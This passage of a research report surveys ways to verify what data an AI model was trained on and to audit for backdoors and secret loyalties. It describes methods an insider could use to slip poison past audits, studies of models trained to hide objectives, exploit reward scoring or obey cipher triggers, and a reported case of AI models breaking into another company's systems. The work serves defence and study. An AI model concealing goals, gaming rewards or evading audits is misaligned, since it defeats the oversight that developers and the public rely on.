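An insider who controls the training program can choose how many steps to affect. Shuffling would spread 250 extra documents over about 250 steps, but about four batches made up entirely of poisoned documents were enough for Souly and colleagues' Pythia backdoor. To have a 95% chance of catching an attack confined to five steps, the auditor would have to replay 45% of the run.

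Fine-tuning takes much less compute to check than pretraining. The 45 billion tokens of post-training data in the Olmo 3 recipe are 0.3% of the example corpus, so an auditor could replay all of the supervised fine-tuning with less compute than it takes to replay 1% of pretraining. A full replay would catch an undeclared file no matter how few steps it affected.

Storage also limits replay, because the auditor needs the weights from just before the step being checked. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes. Saving a copy at every step of a 1.5-million-step run would take 1.2 million terabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would take about 1,200 terabytes, but the auditor might then have to re-run up to 1,000 steps to check one. The paper suggests keeping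 copies from only the latest 100 steps, which would take 81 terabytes and suits an auditor who asks questions during training.

### Why honest re-runs can disagree

Two honest runs on the same data can produce different weights, because computers round the result of nearly every calculation. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit number format:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

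65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. Chips split long sums among many parallel units, and different chips add the parts in different orders. When Badash and colleagues ran the same short calculation on two NVIDIA chips, the L40S returned 0 and the A100 returned 0.0020. Such differences accumulate over a long training run.

An auditor can allow for this by accepting small mismatches. Let W₀ be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, W the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ the auditor's result. Choi and colleagues measure the error as

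error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

The error is the distance between the two results, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below some threshold.

Someone can cheat while staying within the threshold. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes forged transcripts that pass the check despite containing updates that honest training could not produce. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect small changes to the weights, which an attacker could use to insert a backdoor.

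Exact replay removes the need for a threshold. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) had the developer calculate with extra digits, round the results, and record the rounding direction in borderline cases so that an auditor with a different type of chip could copy it. The developer and auditor got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

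Exact replay also makes disputes easy to settle. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, each side builds a Merkle tree over its checkpoints, and the two sides compare trees to find where they first disagree, halving the search range each time. For 1.5 million steps, this takes about 21 comparisons, and a judge then has to examine only one step.

Badash and colleagues imitate the chip in software, without changing the developer's calculations. Running on an ordinary processor, their software reproduced every bit of large matrix multiplications from three generations of NVIDIA chips. An auditor would still need to know the order in which the training software combined results from different chips.

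The most complete demonstration is *OPEN-1B*, by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026). Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and fixed the order of every sum so that replaying a step would give an identical result. It released the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software that lets anyone replay a chosen step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. A single undeclared document in that step would almost certainly change the result. No one with an ordinary computer could replay all of the roughly 81,000 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues hope many volunteers will each check a few.

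Training ran about five times slower than with standard software, a slowdown that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would be unlikely to accept. Getting identical results on one type of hardware adds far less overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, although some ways of splitting a larger model across chips are much harder to make repeatable.

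Large developers want repeatable training for their own reasons, such as finding bugs. *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end. Non-determinism therefore no longer looks like a fundamental barrier to replay at frontier scale. But an auditor who relies on this kind of repeatability needs the same hardware as the developer, and might have to borrow the developer's machines.

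### Looking for traces of recent data

Choi and colleagues also developed a cheaper check that requires no retraining. A model temporarily overfits to text it has just trained on, so it predicts that text unusually well for a while. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

If the transcript is honest, M for the data in a segment should jump at the checkpoint right after it and then slowly decline. This pattern appeared in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained for 18,000 steps for the study, and in the openly available Pythia models. Testing 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the compute needed for training.

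The test detected several kinds of forgery. In one, the developer joins the start of one training run to the end of another to hide what the second run trained on. The later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier data. In another, the developer fabricates checkpoints by averaging two real ones, and these show no sign of recent training on their segment's data. The method can also reveal that a developer skipped data it claimed to have used.

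The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't know which extra text to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the test showed nothing unusual. The weights did move suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the problem. But the smallest addition in that experiment was 5%. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 420,000 tokens, which would be less than 0.1% of a segment in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, where each segment had about 490 million tokens. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors.

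Their defence against substitute datasets is more useful here. The developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into a seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function and r is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character of one document gives a completely different order, so if a developer later removed the poison from its records, the checkpoints would no longer match the records. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that without such a rule, a forger could make it seem that a model both was and wasn't trained on the same example.

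The seed doesn't prevent a developer from following the declared order while inserting undeclared documents between the declared ones, so the auditor still has to replay the affected steps to catch them.

### Proving each step mathematically

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could in principle show, without revealing the data or the weights, that it carried out every training step correctly. The developer turns each step into a very large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and proves that they satisfy the equations. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main shortcut, called sumcheck. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of long sums, and sumcheck reduces checking a sum of 2^n terms to n rounds, so a sum of a billion terms needs only 30. In each round the checker sends a random number, and a developer with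 a false total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that it takes two to four minutes to prove each step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. Xia and colleagues say this is about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. Proving a step that trains the whole model is harder, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports how long a system called Kaizen takes to do so for a small image classifier.

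| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds, on two to four chips |
| Kaizen | One step training all weights | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |

At 249 seconds a step, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours. A developer could manage that for a small but sensitive file. These systems are impractical for pretraining. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a pretraining run would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

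They propose a design that needs less computation, in which the developer commits to selected intermediate results throughout the run and proves only those that an auditor picks at random. They think a working prototype is possible within about three years and would slow training by less than 10%. It would cover the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually perform, whereas earlier systems prove a simplified whole-number version. The design is still only a proposal with 13 open problems, and they call proving the backward pass, in which the model learns from its errors, the riskiest. Because only a sample is checked, the design would also be weaker than a proof of every step against an attack confined to a few steps.

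Some systems with similar names don't prove that the committed data produced the model. Liang and colleagues' "proof of training", which takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, shows only that the finished model reaches a certain score on text the auditor chose. A backdoored model could pass easily, since the auditor's text is unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Trusting the hardware

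A developer could instead train the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Allen and colleagues explain that such hardware can certify which program produced an output, and from what input. If the program rejected any data that didn't match the committed root, the certificate would link the root to the finished weights. This method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof but still slows training somewhat.

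The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all security guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the secret signing key from even one chip. That is a serious weakness if the attacker is a nation-state. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make such chips and that new ones designed for verification would take six to ten years to deploy.

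*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a smaller role for the hardware. Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of every training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that each fingerprint belonged to a declared run. Shavit designed this to help governments find large undeclared runs and says it doesn't apply to small-scale training. An insider could therefore fine-tune a loyalty into the model on a few unmonitored chips. The final weights would then differ from the last checkpoint in the transcript, so an auditor would also have to compare that checkpoint with the model the developer deploys.

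Another option is to record the traffic between machines instead of relying on the AI chips. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network cables capture this traffic, and inspectors re-run random samples in rooms with no outside connection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include similar devices because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent record of calculations that never took place. The devices can't record traffic inside a single machine, so they might miss a small fine-tuning job run on one machine.

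### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, combines replay with a record of every step. It avoids the storage problem by replaying a step while the weights are still in memory. For each step, it records a hash of the data and compact sketches of the weights before and after. The sketch of a weight matrix θ is a hash of the product θQ, where Q is a fixed, narrow matrix. If someone cheats by changing θ by Δ, the sketch stays the same only if ΔQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter many weights, which makes it easier to detect by checking individual weights at random.

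After recording a step, the system derives a random number from the record and uses it to decide whether to replay the step. The developer must commit to the result before learning whether the step will be replayed, so it can't cheat only on the steps that won't be. The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, the overhead was up to 19% in time and 11% in memory, including the replay of 1% of steps.

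An auditor can also ask whether a given passage was in the training data. The records cover the batches the model trained on, so a "no" is stronger evidence than an exclusion proof from a list the developer drew up beforehand. Its strength still depends on the chance that the replays would have caught a false record.

Liu and Sharma tested the system by secretly inserting, removing and swapping training text. They report near-certain detection of amounts of poison that earlier studies had found effective. But they spread these attacks evenly over the run, which makes them easier to detect. An insider who concentrated the poison in five steps would probably still escape detection at the 1% rate. Replaying more steps would help, but it would slow training.

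The replays happen on the developer's own machines, so the system also relies on a small attesting program to choose the steps to replay and sign the records correctly. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer can't imitate it, copy its secrets or alter it without breaking the record, which they call an engineering assumption. It may be reasonable for academic competitions, one of the uses they have in mind, but a company's leadership could assign skilled engineers to spend months defeating the program. A zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly would be safer, but they chose scrambling because it is faster.

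A cheat might also hide the poison in the training code instead of the data, so Liu and Sharma require the code to be short. At four bytes per token, 420,000 tokens of poison take up about 1.7 megabytes. The poison could be compressed, so the limit on code size would have to be well below that.

### Reinforcement learning, secrecy and starting weights

Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its answers during training, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work. Even if the developer commits to each batch of answers as it appears, an auditor needs to know that the model wrote them. Otherwise, an insider could add answers written by hand and label them as the model's.

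To check this, the auditor has to regenerate the answers exactly and score them again. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that even the developer's own programs for generating answers and training on them can calculate different probabilities for the same text, and it offers a method that makes the probabilities match exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that repeatable generation initially reduced speed by about 61.5%, that later work cut the slowdown to about 34%, and that developers have since made whole reinforcement-learning runs reproducible. Tasks that use live websites would be harder to repeat, because the sites may have changed.

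Secrecy is an obstacle for most replay methods. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor can see the data, the weights and the code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. They suggest running the audit on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated privacy-preserving checks with code that the parties could inspect. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and the weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the procedure private and having the developer commit to it.

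Any proof of training also has to start from some set of weights. An insider could secretly train a backdoor into a model, declare the result as the starting point, and report every later step accurately. If the model was trained from scratch, the auditor can require starting weights generated from the seed. If it was built on someone else's model, the auditor also needs a proof for that earlier model. Few developers could currently supply one, so even a perfect proof of fine-tuning might start from a base model whose training nobody has checked.

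### Poison in the declared data

Even if an auditor could verify every step from random starting weights to the deployed model, poisoned data in the committed dataset would pass these checks. An insider could no longer train on a secret file, but could still add the file to the dataset before the developer computed the root. An outsider's poisoned web pages would enter the dataset without an insider's help. In both cases, the developer would have declared the poison as part of the training data, so replay would reproduce the checkpoints exactly and the zero-knowledge proof would be valid.

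With an exact audit, the auditor would know which data the model learned from, but the experiments with number lists and harmless-looking facts show that a reader may not be able to tell what a model will learn from that data. Donaghy and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that such an audit, though it doesn't remove a model's biases, lets an auditor be certain which ones may be present.

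Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could also prove a claim about the dataset's contents, such as that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of it. In the example corpus, 250 poisoned documents would make up 0.0000017% of the data, far below the false-alarm rate of any realistic classifier.

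## What does data access add for auditors who can also test the model?

A proof of training data can establish which data a model was trained on, but an auditor still has to find out what the model learned from it. An auditor with access to both the dataset and the model can use suspicious files to decide what to ask the model, and can search the dataset for files that might explain an odd answer.

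### The auditing game of March 2025

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and they had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model questions failed.

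This comparison can't show how much the training data contributed, because the successful team also had the weights. The weights alone may have helped a lot. Lamerton and Roger attribute the recovery of hidden objectives in that study to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They put the success rate of direct questioning at 0% under realistic conditions.

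### From data to behaviour

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured the dataset's contribution more directly. It studied attackers who use a company's public fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, audited eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10. The malicious datasets had all passed content moderation because each example looked harmless by itself.

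The table shows how many audits of malicious models scored above a threshold that 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models also exceeded.

| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The dataset and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
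| The dataset, questions and the standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The dataset, questions and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The 5% column is a better guide than the 1% column, which depends on a single false alarm because there were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools. One set with nearly all the tools caught 4.2% of malicious models at the 1% threshold and 59.5% at the 5% threshold. In both columns, the dataset alone was far more useful than questions alone.

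The agent did best when it used the data to design a test. In one audit, it read three training examples, worked out the cipher they used, and put a harmful question in that cipher to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer, also in cipher. In another audit, the agent found a trigger in the data and confirmed that starting a message with it bypassed the model's safety training. An auditor without the dataset would have had to guess the cipher or the trigger.

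The agent still usually missed attacks in which only 1% of the examples were malicious, unless another model first summarised the entire file. It did worst on number lists written by a misaligned teacher model, which is consistent with the experiments on harmless-looking data. It also gave high scores to some harmless models, sometimes with good reason, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards too. Egler and colleagues reduced these errors by having another agent review ten separate audits. With only the dataset and questions, the combined review caught 49.4% of malicious models without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

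The attacks in this study removed safeguards, and the agent knew which kind of harm to look for. With a secret loyalty, the most useful clue in the data is probably the principal's name. When Lamerton and Roger told their auditors which situations activated the loyalty but not whom it served, their fixed sets of questions still never detected it. When they named the principal instead, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method.

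An auditor could try every plausible combination of principal and activating situation, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 200 possible principals, 50 situations and 20 test conversations for each combination, the auditor would need 200,000 conversations. If a file in the training data pointed to one principal, 1,000 would be enough. The auditor would also need to repeat the test with other names, because models not trained to be loyal sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. In one such comparison, where the auditor was also given the activating situation, the detection rate was 18% for the true principal and 4% to 8% for four others.

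### The benchmarks of 2026

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that has learned a model's secret can't search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to confess. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool.

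This is a much broader test of auditing methods, but none of its 13 sets of tools includes the training data. Goyal and colleagues vary an auditor's "data", but they mean the number of questions the auditor can ask. So these newer studies don't show what the training data contributed in the 2025 game. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their training data along with the models, so other researchers could now compare audits with and without it.

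Their results suggest that data access would help most when a model has learned its behaviour from example conversations rather than from documents describing it. The agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs, averaged across tools, on document-trained models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on conversation-trained models given the stronger kind. Example conversations are a common form of post-training data, so testing the model may be least effective where an insider is most likely to have planted something.

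One of the better tools recovers hints of the training data by making the model write the user's side of a conversation. A model trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. An agent using the tool then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two such models. An auditor with the training conversations could have looked for such users directly.

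### From behaviour to data

Training-data attribution starts with an odd answer and ranks the training examples by how much they contributed to it. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the answer changed, but this is unaffordable for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence = gᵀ · H⁻¹ · g′

Here g measures how the loss on the odd answer changes as each weight changes, and g′ measures the same for a training example. If the two point in similar directions, training on the example probably made the odd answer more likely. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse reduces the contribution of weight changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

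For a model with 70 billion weights, g′ has 70 billion numbers for every training example, so practical methods compress it. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) built a compressed index for a model of that size and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The smallest version took up about 360 gigabytes, and comparing 1,000 answers with every example took under four minutes. They believe this is the first reusable index of its kind at that scale. To build one, a developer has to compute a gradient for every example, which is similar to training on the dataset again.

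At the same rates, an index of the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples in *Alignment Pretraining* would be about 200 gigabytes, and running 1,000 queries on it would take two minutes. An index of the example corpus would be 1,400 terabytes, and the same queries would take about ten days on the same hardware. *LoRIF* leaves pretraining-scale tests for future work.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation further by leaving out H and computing gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers. Processing 939,343 post-training examples took about an hour on eight H100 chips, so computation is no longer a serious obstacle for post-training data.

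### How well attribution finds planted examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-parameter model answer science questions incorrectly. They scored each attribution method's ranking of training examples by average precision, roughly the share of poisoned examples among those an auditor reads going down the ranking. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one scored 0.105.

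The best method scored 0.872 by adding up gradients from several checkpoints and measuring how strongly the model favoured the attacker's chosen answer. It scored 0.481 when it measured the loss on the whole response instead. Three other gradient methods scored between 0.09 and 0.22, whatever they measured. Removing the training examples in the top 10% of the best ranking cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, which is good evidence that those examples caused the backdoor. An auditor may therefore need checkpoints from training as well as the final model, and has to choose carefully what to measure.

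*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a similar test with 250 poisoned examples among 5,000. Gradient methods did poorly, but a method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

In both tests, poison made up a large share of the data, and the researchers already had a prompt that activated the backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see an odd answer to trace. Attribution is therefore better suited to explaining a known backdoor than to finding a new one.

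Data access can also help auditors link a behaviour to data that looks unrelated. Reddy and colleagues studied models that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers on other subjects. They ranked the code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example outranked a random secure one 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for another, compared with 50% by chance. This method could help with data that readers can't recognise as harmful, but the second result is weak.

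Influence estimates also have more general weaknesses. In a small test with 1,024 training examples, *LoRIF* compared its estimates with the measured effect of removing single examples and found a rank correlation of only 0.40. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document may score highly because it shares a feature with the answer other than the one being investigated. For instance, a search for the source of a French answer praising a politician might mostly return documents in French. It is also unclear whether gradients beat simple keyword search, since *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes benchmarks with conflicting results.

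An auditor should therefore treat the top-ranked examples as leads and check them by retraining the model without them. This is practical for a fine-tuning file but not for a full pretraining run.

### Who could have access

Regulators, government institutes and auditors under contract could all do this work. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators who work inside companies and have deep access, and many outside auditors who have more independence but less access. But evaluators inside a company may still have limited access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

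A regulator with legal powers would be in a stronger position, although it is unclear whether the EU's AI Office could demand a whole dataset. Government institutes may have more technical skill and access to intelligence about likely attackers. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models, which would show whether auditors can find a known attack. They also propose a centre where developers and national security agencies would share threat information. If an auditor found poisoned web pages in one developer's data, the centre could warn other developers without revealing the full list of sources.

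But a government could also be the principal, so no government's institute should be the only auditor. A second auditor, chosen by someone else, would make it harder for a government or a company's leaders to suppress a finding.

### Confidential access or publication

Publishing a dataset would let many more people read it, including some who might recognise a source that an auditor would overlook, but it would also help attackers and competitors. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that developers report their safeguards against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account could serve as a roadmap for malicious insiders. The case for confidentiality is strongest for post-training files, filter rules and records of who approved what. Auditors can still publish their conclusions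 and say which data and models they could examine.

Developers have several objections even to confidential access, including cost and the risk of leaks. Having a strong model read all the post-training data would cost little compared with training. Leaks are a more serious concern, because a copy held by an auditor gives thieves a second target. The auditor could work on the developer's premises instead, but would then depend on machines that the developer controls.

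Post-training data may also include users' private conversations. The developer could mask names before the audit, but masking every name would remove the best clue to a secret loyalty. It would be better to mask the names of private individuals and leave those of politicians, executives, companies and governments visible.

The hardest problem is an insider who chooses what the auditor sees. A senior employee could withhold the poisoned file or direct the auditor's questions to a clean copy of the model. Goyal and colleagues studied a related trick, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. In their tests on small classifiers, detecting this depended on access to the model's internal layers.

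The best safeguards for the data are an early commitment to it and a replay of the fine-tuning. The auditor should also keep some test methods secret from the company's staff, since an insider who knew them could rewrite the poisoned data until it passed the tests.

### Post-training data or web text

If a developer will open only part of its data, the post-training files are usually the better choice for finding a secret loyalty.

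| | Post-training data | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Size used here | 2.1 million examples | 15 billion documents |
| Who can most easily tamper with it | Insiders and vendors | Outsiders |
| Size of a gradient index at *LoRIF*'s smallest setting | 200 gigabytes | 1,400 terabytes |
| Confirming a lead by retraining | Affordable | Usually too expensive |
| Evidence that it helps auditors who can test the model | Egler and colleagues' experiments | No comparable experiment |

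The auditor needs every post-training file, along with the records of how any synthetic data was made.

For web text, being able to search the data may be nearly as useful to auditors as having a full copy, because a suspicious post-training file or an odd answer from the model can give them a name or phrase to search for.
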